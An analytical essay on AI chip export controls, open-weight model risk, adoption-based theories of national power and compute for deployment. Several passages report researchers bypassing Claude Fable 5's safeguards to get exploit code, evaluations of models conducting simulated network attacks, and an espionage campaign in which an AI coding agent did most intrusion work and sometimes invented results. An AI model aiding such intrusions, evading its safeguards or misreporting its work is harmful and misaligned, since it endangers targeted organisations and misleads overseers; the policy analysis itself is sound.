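The largest open-weight models need more chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Holding them all would take about 70 gaming chips with 32 gigabytes of memory each, at a cost of up to $175,000. Chip controls might make it harder to run a model like this privately during its first months, until a smaller model matches it. They would do little to stop a group that rented the chips for an afternoon, unless the cloud company checked its customers.

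Specialised biological models can need little computing power to train as well as to run. In about four days, one Nvidia H100 running at 30 per cent of its rated speed could do all the arithmetic used to train the protein program AlphaFold. Some biological models need far more, but a limit on large clusters would miss any that need as little as AlphaFold. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for biological risk. The Forum's members instead ask whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or release a biological threat.

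That test requires a baseline. Anthropic compares its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon and Meta use whatever is publicly available now. The Forum warns that a moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise in absolute ability. Each new model may add little to what people could already get, even as the total help available keeps growing. The company Reflection used a moving baseline in November 2026, when it tested whether its new model Beam gave novices more help than Kimi K3 in planning a biological attack (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but once one company has published a capable model, it allows others to publish equally capable ones and truthfully report that they have added no risk.

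Controls on materials are more durable than controls on chips, because an attacker needs DNA, equipment and a place to work however cheap AI models become. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders and customers without knowing whether AI was involved. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all recommend this screening, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite it as a precedent for safeguards on AI models.

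### Licences for models

In June 2026 the US government tried to control a dangerous ability by restricting the models that had it. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

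On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The order covered all foreign nationalities and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone.

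The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. On 26 June the department exempted selected American organisations and their foreign staff so that they could use Mythos 5. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks itself and deal with them, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

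The withdrawal probably didn't deny attackers much. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The tested models included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the American order did not cover. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this conclusion. The government did not publish its order or its evidence at the time, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out, so outsiders could not compare the two accounts.

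The episode led Anthropic to train a better filter, which by the company's own figures blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests.

Controlling access to a closed model has two advantages over chip controls. The order took effect within days, whereas chip controls act slowly through the supply of hardware. It also restricted use of the model's abilities directly, so falling training costs did not weaken it. But nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous users, since the order would have let an American terrorist use the model while blocking a British hospital's security team.

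Its legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and had said in its published opinions that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued. A future government could fix these problems with a clearer law and better checks on users, but it could not recall a model whose weights were already public.

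### An open model two weeks later

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks after Fable 5 came back, and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the model before then. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows a clear gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models.

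In the first test, the models had to build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did so with 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But Kimi K3 made more partial progress than GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight hacking model of the previous month, scoring 32 per cent against 24 per cent.

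The second test was the simulated attack on a company network that AISI had used for earlier open-weight models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest closed models.

These figures do not directly measure the danger to a real company. The simulated network had no defenders, raised no alarms that mattered and contained a path deliberately built for the attacker, and the testers gave the models a way in. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what the models could do at full ability. A criminal using the public version of a closed model would meet those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The weaker open model may therefore be more useful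 to someone who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot later published the weights. The gap in writing working attacks had narrowed by October, when another open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was producing them from Firefox's security fixes. That was a different test, but Kimi K3's failure on all 41 Chrome tasks had reassured defenders about open-weight models in general for only a few months.

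### When the quantity of compute matters

Some attackers, such as a group that releases a pathogen or shuts down a power grid, may cause a catastrophe in a single attempt. Running one copy of a model for several weeks could give them enough help, so doubling the price of compute would hardly affect them. Other attackers cause more harm the more attacks they carry out. A criminal gang that extorts companies earns more by attacking a thousand networks than by attacking one, and each additional attack uses more compute.

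More attempts can also make up for a weaker model. If a model completes an attack with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At Kimi K3's success rate of one in ten, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. At rates of six or seven in ten, two or three attempts would be enough. Repetition works less well on real networks than this calculation implies, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. It also doesn't help with a task that a model cannot do at all.

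AISI estimated that one full run of the simulated network attack cost $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. At $46 a run, 22 attempts on one network would cost about $1,000, and 22 attempts on each of 10,000 networks would cost about $10 million. If chip controls doubled the price of compute, a gang with a fixed budget could attack only half as many networks. That would reduce the harm the gang does, but controls cannot offer the same reduction against a group that needs only one success. A gang could also switch to a cheaper model, and the prices AISI compared span far more than a factor of two.

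So far, attackers have needed people as well as computing power. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's own coding agent against about thirty organisations and left it to do an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and people had to check the agent's results because it sometimes invented them. More reliable models would need much less checking, and the supply of compute would then become a tighter limit on the number of attacks.

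That group needed no AI chips of its own because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled, which also gave Anthropic a chance to notice the campaign. An attacker who runs an open-weight model can avoid that kind of detection but has to buy chips or rent them from a company that does not check its customers closely. Chip controls and customer checks are therefore most useful against large-scale crime, where attackers need a lot of compute for a long time and have trouble hiding it.

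Defenders also benefit from having more compute. A large software company can run thousands of agents to look for flaws in its own products, and controls that keep most chips with legitimate owners help it search more thoroughly than a gang can. Relative compute therefore matters here, even though the risk is misuse. But finding a flaw protects only the organisations that install the fix, so a hospital that has not installed last year's updates gets little protection from a software company's larger supply of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the campaigns observed so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords.

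## Does national power come from inventing the best AI or from using it widely?

An AI model adds to a country's power only if the country's companies, government and armed forces use it, so a country with slightly worse models might gain more from AI by using them more widely. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that wide use mattered more than invention in earlier technological revolutions. People who want chip controls to keep the United States ahead of China usually measure the lead by comparing the two countries' best models, which leaves out how widely each country uses them.

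### Two theories of technology and power

Ding criticizes the leading-sector theory of national power. In this theory, a country that dominates a fast-growing industry can export at monopoly profits until others learn to make the same goods, and it can invest those profits in further growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024) quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". A government that believes this will support its best scientists and firms and try to keep their discoveries from leaking abroad.

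Ding's own theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. In an interview with The Wire China, he describes them as technologies that keep improving, are useful in many industries, and have their full effect only after other technologies and working practices have changed to suit them.

Electricity shows why the last of these takes so long. In a steam-powered factory, one central engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who switched to electricity at first used each motor to drive a group of machines, which changed little. The large gains came when they gave every machine its own motor and redesigned their factories' layouts. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on American manufacturing until the 1920s.

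Every industry has to work out such changes for itself. Ding therefore expects the advantage to go to the country with the most competent ordinary engineers, even if the best inventors live elsewhere. He calls the schools and training systems that produce these engineers "skill infrastructure". Over several decades, wide adoption raises productivity, which sustains economic growth. Ding told ChinaTalk that economic strength is the easiest form of power to convert into others, including military strength.

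### Three industrial revolutions

Ding's first case is Britain between about 1780 and 1840. The leading-sector account credits cotton textiles and inventors such as James Watt, but British productivity and industrial output did not rise sharply until decades after the first spinning machines. Ding attributes the rise to the gradual spread of iron machinery through many industries, which depended on a large number of mechanics with a good general knowledge of machines. Many of them learned at evening lectures and mechanics' institutes. In ECIPE's interview *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, he rejects cheap coal as a rival explanation because the Netherlands also had it by the time iron machinery spread.

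In the second case, from 1870 to 1914, Germany led the world in chemistry and dominated the market for synthetic dyes, and American students went there for their doctorates. Yet the United States overtook Britain in productivity and Germany never did. Ding credits American manufacturers' adoption of machine tools that cut parts precisely enough to be interchangeable, so the owner of a broken rifle could replace one part instead of the whole weapon. The method spread to sewing machines, bicycles and many other products. American universities also turned chemistry into a practical engineering subject, and their graduates applied it to petroleum and food preservation. Ding uses this case to show that a country can become the leading economic power without leading in invention.

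The third case tests the leading-sector theory with a country that led new industries but did not become the leading power. By the 1980s Japan dominated the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power. Its productivity reached about 90 per cent of the American level and then stalled in the 1990s. Ding argues that Japanese businesses were slow to adopt computers because Japan trained too few software engineers. It had excellent departments at a few universities but no broad training system, and it attracted few foreign engineers. If he is right, dominating new industries is not enough to make a country the leading power.

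Ding's critics mostly accept that earlier scholars paid too much attention to leading sectors. But the reviewers in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which includes a reply by Ding, question both his cases and their usefulness to governments.

David Kang, one of the reviewers, doubts that Japan could ever have overtaken the United States. With at most half the American population, Japan would have needed at least twice the American output per person to have the larger economy. Kang also blames Japan's unwillingness to reform its economy. Ding replies that he measures power by both the size and the efficiency of an economy, and that Japan was a serious rival by this measure. In the early 1990s its output per person peaked at around 85 per cent of the American figure, and its total output reached 71 per cent.

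Kang's point about population makes Japan a weaker test of what decides which country leads, since Japan might well have stayed second even if it had adopted computers quickly. It weakens Ding's claim about productivity less, because a smaller population does not explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up. Failed reforms might explain it, though, and Ding himself told ChinaTalk that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part. Japan's case therefore cannot show how much was due to slow computerisation rather than these other causes.

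Drezner mainly objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, which makes the theory a poor guide to policy. Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs, such as how many technical fields mention a new technology in their patents. By that measure, AI looks more general than biotechnology or blockchain. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two other reviewers, point out that Ding does not say in advance what good skill infrastructure looks like, and he concedes this. He says the institutions changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees while their function stayed the same. That is a reasonable description of history, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because any training that turned out to work can count as the right kind.

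### Electricity goes to war

Robert Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), raised another objection when he interviewed Ding in ITIF's *General-Purpose Technologies and the Rise of Great Nations, With Jeffrey Ding* (2024). A country might use AI to make its insurance industry the world's most productive, he said, and still lose a war because it could not make drones and missiles. Ding agreed that countries should not abandon leading industries, especially for military purposes. But he compared today's talk of AI superweapons to late-nineteenth-century predictions that electric rays would sweep battlefields. Electricity instead helped armed forces through communications, transport, coastal defence and supply.

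In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) develop this comparison into a theory of military power. They argue that a general-purpose technology affects armed forces through many separate improvements, and indirectly by making the country's factories more productive. Britain had 154 aeroplanes when the First World War began, and by the end of the war its factories were making 30,000 a year with the help of cheap electricity. This partly answers Atkinson, since it shows a productive economy switching to weapons production. But the switch took four years, and a country might not have that long in a war over Taiwan, for example.

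The military effects of electricity also came slowly. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The United States Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, partly because senior officers thought it threatened their authority at sea.

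Other scholars expected general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps. The political scientist Michael Horowitz suggested in 2018 that if commercial companies drive progress in AI, armed forces around the world could obtain it quickly. Ding and Dafoe disagree, because an army can buy a dynamo much more easily than it can put electricity to use throughout its operations. They predict that the advantage will go to armed forces that can draw engineers, equipment and ideas from a strong civilian industry.

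Ding and Dafoe test this by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military pioneered radio jamming in 1904 and had good electric mines, but the country lacked leading electrical companies and imported important components. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could follow Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men. Russia might have been bad at adopting any new weapon, so Ding and Dafoe also look at submarines, which have few non-military uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some of them as good as any abroad.

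The comparison is clever but rests on one technology and two countries. As Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, a single case may not generalise, and AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as its ability to act autonomously. Submarines are also an imperfect control, since the Russian ones depended on German engines.

Russia's experience fits the same pattern. The U.S. Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* describes continuous upgrades to Russian drones through early 2026, including a reconnaissance aircraft that detects, identifies and tracks targets automatically. It argues that shortages drove this innovation, which challenges the usual assumption that an advantage in military AI comes from abundant resources. But a good drone, like a good submarine, is a narrow achievement. Russia's drones show that controls on large data centres may not keep useful AI out of particular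 weapons, but not whether Russia could introduce AI throughout its armed forces.

The American military has the opposite problem. It has access to the best models but may be slow to use them. A January 2026 Pentagon strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release and sets up a board that can waive many of the department's rules on testing, contracting and hiring. War on the Rocks objects that the strategy postponed guidance on how to use the models, and that without trained staff and suitable infrastructure, most adoption will come from a few enthusiastic offices. A Carnegie Endowment study (2026) finds that AI is playing a growing part in intelligence analysis and decision support, but that physical systems such as autonomous drones are likely to be harder to introduce.

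Some analysts care less about how widely an armed force uses a technology than about how quickly it adapts. Clark, Patt and Crone, in *The Quick and the Dead*, argue that a lasting advantage goes to the side that can change its software, hardware and tactics across the whole force before the enemy has responded to its last change. This is closer to Toner's description of a contest between decision loops. A better model might help directly in such a contest by finding the next change sooner, but the force would still have to be able to put that change into effect. If the American military took two years longer than China's to put a new model to use, the delay would be more than three times as long as the seven-month American lead in models.

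### Is the United States or China better at adopting AI?

When Ding sorted the indicators in global technology rankings, China came roughly in the top ten for its capacity to innovate, but only around fortieth for its capacity to spread innovations. He thinks many people assume that China is better at deploying technology than inventing it because of a few striking examples, such as high-speed rail, which the Chinese government could order and pay for, and mobile payments, which cost users almost nothing. Businesses have to judge for themselves whether expensive software is worth buying, and Ding told The Wire China that Chinese firms lag far behind American ones in adopting computers, industrial software and cloud computing.

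Ding counted universities with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. He treats having one such researcher as a low bar for being able to train ordinary AI engineers. The measure is indirect because it counts institutions rather than graduates, and a university can teach people to apply AI without publishing research on it. He also reports that the share of AI papers written jointly by university and company researchers is at least twice as high in the United States, which suggests that ideas move more easily between universities and companies there.

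How far China leads in adopting industrial robots depends on the measure. China installed more of them in 2022 than the rest of the world combined. Ding says China ranks much lower in robots per worker and some of its factories do not use theirs effectively. Atkinson replies that a robot costs about the same everywhere but saves less money where wages are low. Chinese wages are about a quarter of American wages, so by his estimate China has adopted far more robots than one would expect at its wage level.

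These figures mostly measure the ability to adopt AI, and Ding gathered them for a book published in 2024, so they don't show how widely either economy has adopted the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026. Newer announcements can also mislead. Ding dismisses claims by Chinese hospitals to have integrated DeepSeek's models as publicity stunts, and he is also unimpressed by American companies where one employee experiments with ChatGPT. Kang notes that Ding's own book attributes 78 per cent of China's growth from 1978 to 2007 to rising efficiency. China may therefore be better at absorbing new technology than the rankings suggest. An American advantage in adoption is plausible, but much less certain than the American lead in frontier models.

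### When AI can do the work of adoption

Ding does not expect AI to have a huge effect on productivity anywhere before 2030. He dates the current technology to 2012, when a program called AlexNet showed that deep learning could beat older methods of recognising images. Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI took as long as electricity did, its most important military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. In *Who will win the AI race?*, a Good Authority interview from December 2025, Ding still argued that adoption would decide the contest.

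Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might differ from electricity and other earlier technologies because it can replace workers quickly and drive its own spread. Ding did not take up this question in his reply, though it matters a great deal to his theory. If the main obstacle to adoption is a shortage of competent engineers, and AI systems can do their work, a country could overcome the shortage without waiting for its universities to train more people, and China's smaller number of suitable universities would matter less. For example, an AI agent could connect a small manufacturer's old stock-control software to a new system, write instructions for the staff and answer their questions.

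AI would not remove every delay. Someone would still have to rebuild the factory, and a captain who does not want headquarters giving orders on his ship would still object, even if the software were easy to install. Ding also cites research from 2015 that found the gap between leading companies in different countries was shrinking, while the gap between those companies and the rest of their own economies was growing. Ideas were already crossing borders easily, but ordinary firms were not using them. AI agents might reverse that trend by doing work that small firms cannot afford to hire people for. Adoption will most likely speed up a great deal in software and office work and much less in hospitals, factories and armed forces.

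This would also make computing power more important to adoption. A country with too few engineers can train more, but it needs chips to run AI agents. The number of agents it can run depends on how much computing power it has and how efficiently its models use it.

### What this means for chip controls

A control on a rival's best model can have a different effect from a control on its total compute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader's model raises productivity by 10 per cent wherever people use it and the rival's raises it by 8 per cent. If the leader uses AI in a fifth of its economy and the rival in half, the leader gains 2 per cent overall and the rival gains 4 per cent. If a control limited the rival's best model to a 6 per cent productivity gain, the rival would still gain 3 per cent overall. If a control instead left the rival with enough chips to use its existing model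 in only a fifth of its economy, it would gain only 1.6 per cent.

A policy that only delays a rival's best model may therefore leave most of the rival's power intact. Limiting the rival's total compute could reduce its use of AI across its economy. The effect also depends on how the rival divides its chips between training models and running them.

Ding is sceptical of the American emphasis on export controls. He thinks officials worry too much about stopping inventions from reaching China and too little about training engineers at home. He also wants American universities and small businesses to have easier access to compute because it would help them adopt AI. By the same reasoning, restricting a rival's access to compute would slow its adoption of AI. Horowitz acknowledged that compute might be so expensive that only the wealthiest countries could afford advanced military AI.

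A limit on total compute works only if chips are what the rival lacks. If Chinese companies are slow to adopt AI because they have too few engineers or little money for software, they may leave some of their chips idle, and a moderate cut in supply would have little effect on them. As AI agents take over more of the work, demand for chips should grow and the limit should start to matter. But models need less compute to run each year, so the same chips can support more use. The rival can still increase its use of AI under a fixed limit, but more slowly than with more chips.

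Both policies serve frontier-relative goals. Limiting a rival's best model widens the gap between the two countries' best models, and limiting its total compute changes the *compute ratio*, which is one country's total AI compute divided by the other's. Neither policy prevents anyone from gaining a particular dangerous ability, since a country with a fifth of its rival's compute can still run many copies of any single model.

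The two policies also have to last for different lengths of time. If a short race to build the most advanced AI decides which country is more powerful, as some people expect, delaying China by a year at the right moment could be enough. If power comes from decades of adoption, the United States and its allies would have to limit China's compute for decades, while Huawei and other Chinese companies worked to replace the missing chips.

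## Does military advantage depend on compute for training or for running AI?

A country with few AI chips can put many of them into one training run and produce a model close to the world's best, but it then has little compute left to run that model. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, made this argument in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year and thought this would matter less than most people assumed. Chinese models have stayed several months behind, but the rest of his argument does not depend on that forecast.

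Heim compares AI chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with one production line can make a flagship product, but it cannot make many copies, spread its costs over large volumes or try many new designs. Similarly, a country short of chips can train a competitive model but can support fewer leading developers, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. Heim also describes AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on a country's compute. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the compute can deploy about ten times as many of these employees.

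He was writing mainly about economic strength. Whether the argument also applies to military strength depends on how much compute military tasks need and how much a government could divert from civilian use.

### How much compute each country has

Heim's article gives two different ratios of American to Chinese compute. Heim writes that the United States has roughly ten times as much as China, but his chart shows the United States with 77 per cent of the total and China with 12 per cent, or about 6.4 to 1. He does not explain the difference. A reader who relied on the text would overestimate the American advantage in AI workers by more than half.

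The newer estimates also vary, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China made itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The gap is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share of new compute at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

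Counting by owner gives a larger gap. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute and five American companies own more than 70 per cent, a ratio of about 14 to 1. This count leaves out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count all the compute Chinese organisations can use, and estimates it at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, or about an eighth of the world's total. Even if Americans could use all the rest, their advantage would be only about 6 to 1. The plausible range for China is 1.8 million to 4.8 million, which would put the ratio between 10 to 1 and 3 to 1. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its own figures for China are lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers could verify.

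A ratio of 6 or 7 to 1 is therefore a better working figure for peacetime than 10 to 1, but it could change quickly in a war. More than a third of ChinaTalk's total, about a million H100s, is compute that Chinese companies rent abroad, and the United States and its partners would probably try to cut it off. If they succeeded, China would have about 9 per cent of the world's compute. Data centres are also targets, and *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) mentions Iran's use of drones against them. A government can protect a model's weights by keeping copies in several bunkers, but it cannot protect a hundred thousand chips that way.

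### How ten to one becomes nineteen to one

Suppose one country has 1,000 units of compute, another has 100, and training a frontier model takes 50. Both can train the model, but the first then has 950 units left to run it and the second has 50, so a 10-to-1 advantage in total compute becomes a 19-to-1 advantage in deployment. If the two totals are A and B and training takes T, the deployment ratio is (A − T) / (B − T), which rises steeply as T approaches B, the smaller total.

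| Units needed for training | Larger country has left | Smaller country has left | Deployment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 990 | 90 | 11 to 1 |
| 50 | 950 | 50 | 19 to 1 |
| 90 | 910 | 10 | 91 to 1 |
| 110 | 890 | Cannot train the model | None |

In the last row, the smaller country can no longer train a frontier model, so it can't keep up in quality as Heim claimed. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projects that a single frontier model will require millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. Heim also warned that export controls might have more effect as training clusters grow.

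How soon this happens depends on how fast training runs grow compared with the smaller country's supply of chips. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the smaller country's 100 units grew at that rate and the training requirement grew fourfold a year, the requirement would exceed its whole stock in the fourth year. If its stock only doubled each year, training would take all of it after one year. Chinese supply may well grow more slowly than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

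The size of individual data centres may matter sooner than the national total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If its chips worked as efficiently as Nvidia's, Horinger could do the arithmetic to train a model the size of GPT-4 in about ten days. A training run a hundred times larger would take more than two and a half years there and about nine weeks at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese companies have divided domestically made chips among many developers and that these chips often have defects. Both problems make large training runs harder.

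Chinese developers may still find ways to combine the chips they have. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips. But Chinese models may also fall further behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap at up to nine months, compared with an average of seven since 2023.

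The example also leaves out the period after training, when the 50 units become free to run the model. If training takes three months of each year, the smaller country averages 87.5 units for deployment, and the ratio over the year is about 11 to 1. The larger country is also unlikely to stop at one training run. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between running models and research, which includes training. If the larger country did the same, it would have 500 units for deployment against the smaller country's 50, and the ratio would return to 10 to 1. The extra research would presumably give it better models.

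A smaller country that copied a model, through distillation, theft or a download, would save most of the 50 units. In the table's last row, the smaller country cannot train the model but can run a copy on all 100 of its units, so the larger country, with 890, has an advantage of only 8.9 to 1. Copying would work only while someone else's model was available, and most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. If Chinese companies could no longer train them, China would depend more on theft and distillation.

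### Reasoning models, agents and the H20

*Ban the H20*, a 2025 ChinaTalk article by Somala, describes three developments that have made deployment compute more valuable. Reasoning models use more compute for each answer, and developers can train the next model on the best of the text these models write. Agents work on a task for hours, checking results and trying again. AI systems that conduct AI research need compute both to run and to carry out the experiments they propose. Because companies now build better models partly by running existing ones, a shortage of deployment compute can eventually slow a country's progress on frontier models as well.

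Running a model depends more on a chip's memory speed than training does. A model can read a long text all at once, but it writes one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must fetch the model's weights and its stored record of the preceding text from memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting. Somala reports that chips achieve only about 10 per cent of their rated FLOP when they generate text, compared with 30 to 50 per cent in training. A chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory can therefore be very good for running models even if it is poor for training them.

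American rules limited chips' arithmetic speed, so Nvidia designed the H20 for China with about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, but more memory than the H100 and faster access to it. When few users share a chip, the H20 can generate text about 20 per cent faster than an H100. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought nearly 1.5 million H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Those chips equal 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but might equal 1.8 million in the speed at which they can generate text under the best conditions. Most estimates of national compute use arithmetic speed and so may understate how many AI workers China can run.

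Somala argued for a ban on sales to China because the country's need for deployment compute would keep growing and because older chips stay useful for running models long after they become obsolete for training. China could keep running models for years on chips it imported before a ban, so delay would make a ban less effective. Supporters of continued sales replied that the chips were already out of date, and that selling them would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia's software, whereas a ban would push them towards Huawei.

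Chinese companies clearly wanted the H20, and ByteDance and Tencent ordered more after DeepSeek released models that attracted many users. The ban's effect is less clear. Nvidia's official exports stopped, and by Epoch AI's count Huawei became China's largest source of AI compute, at least by the rated speed of its chips. This is partly what opponents of the ban had predicted, but it does not show that Huawei replaced all the compute China lost. The US government later allowed sales again, but Beijing discouraged them. According to GuruFocus' *China's AI Gambit*, in September 2025 Nvidia had licences but had not yet shipped any H20s, because Chinese officials had advised companies to avoid them. The Chinese government was apparently willing to give up some compute for running AI to help its own chip industry.

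More efficient models could also offset a shortage of chips. Somala cites an estimate that DeepSeek's R1 cost about 1/27 as much to run as OpenAI's o1. Somala calculates that a country with a fifteenth of its rival's hardware but models 30 times as efficient could do twice as much work as its rival. This advantage would disappear if the rival's models became equally efficient. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so American companies could adopt them.

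Newer chips may also be increasing their lead over older ones in running agents. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute, measured by arithmetic speed, grew 2.6-fold. If much of the difference comes from newer chips, a country that relies on older ones is falling behind in deployment faster than measures of arithmetic speed suggest.

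### Chinese companies ration their services

If Heim is right, Chinese companies should be able to build good models but have trouble serving everyone who wants to use them. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released its GLM-4.7 model in December 2025. Demand for its coding product then overwhelmed its servers, and it limited new sign-ups to 20 per cent of the previous daily number, according to a commentary for the Asia Society that supports tighter controls. The commentary also cites frequent disruptions in DeepSeek's service. Feith, another supporter of strict controls, notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly said that limited access to advanced chips is the main constraint on their ambitions.

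These reports fit Heim's prediction, but export controls are only one possible cause. American companies are short of chips too. CNAS, a Washington think tank, calls for more public funding for compute and opposes exports to China partly because every chip sold there is one fewer for American companies (CNAS 2026). Any company may also have to turn customers away when its product suddenly becomes popular.

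Chan told a committee of the US Congress in 2026 that Chinese AI laboratories lack compute because of limited capital as well as export controls. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Even without export controls, the Chinese companies could not afford as many chips as the two American ones.

Some Chinese chips may also be idle. A companion article by ChinaTalk, which estimates China's compute from the demand for it, assumes that only 10 to 30 per cent of the country's installed AI chips are working at any given moment. If that assumption is roughly correct, one company can run out of compute while another leaves its chips unused. A government that wanted more compute for its armed forces could then requisition idle chips before it had to interrupt anyone's service.

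### How much compute military tasks take

Drones need the least compute. The model usually has to run on the aircraft because the enemy may jam its radio link. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of weights, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small module with roughly a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200. The paper also describes Zhousidun, an image dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Such models take little compute to train or to run.

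Gupta and Reddie conclude that limits on compute give governments false reassurance about AI weapons. Their conclusion is convincing for drones and target recognition, but armed forces also want AI for work that takes much more compute. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, reports in *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) that China is developing military AI for data processing, decision-making and influencing what people believe, as well as for unmanned vehicles.

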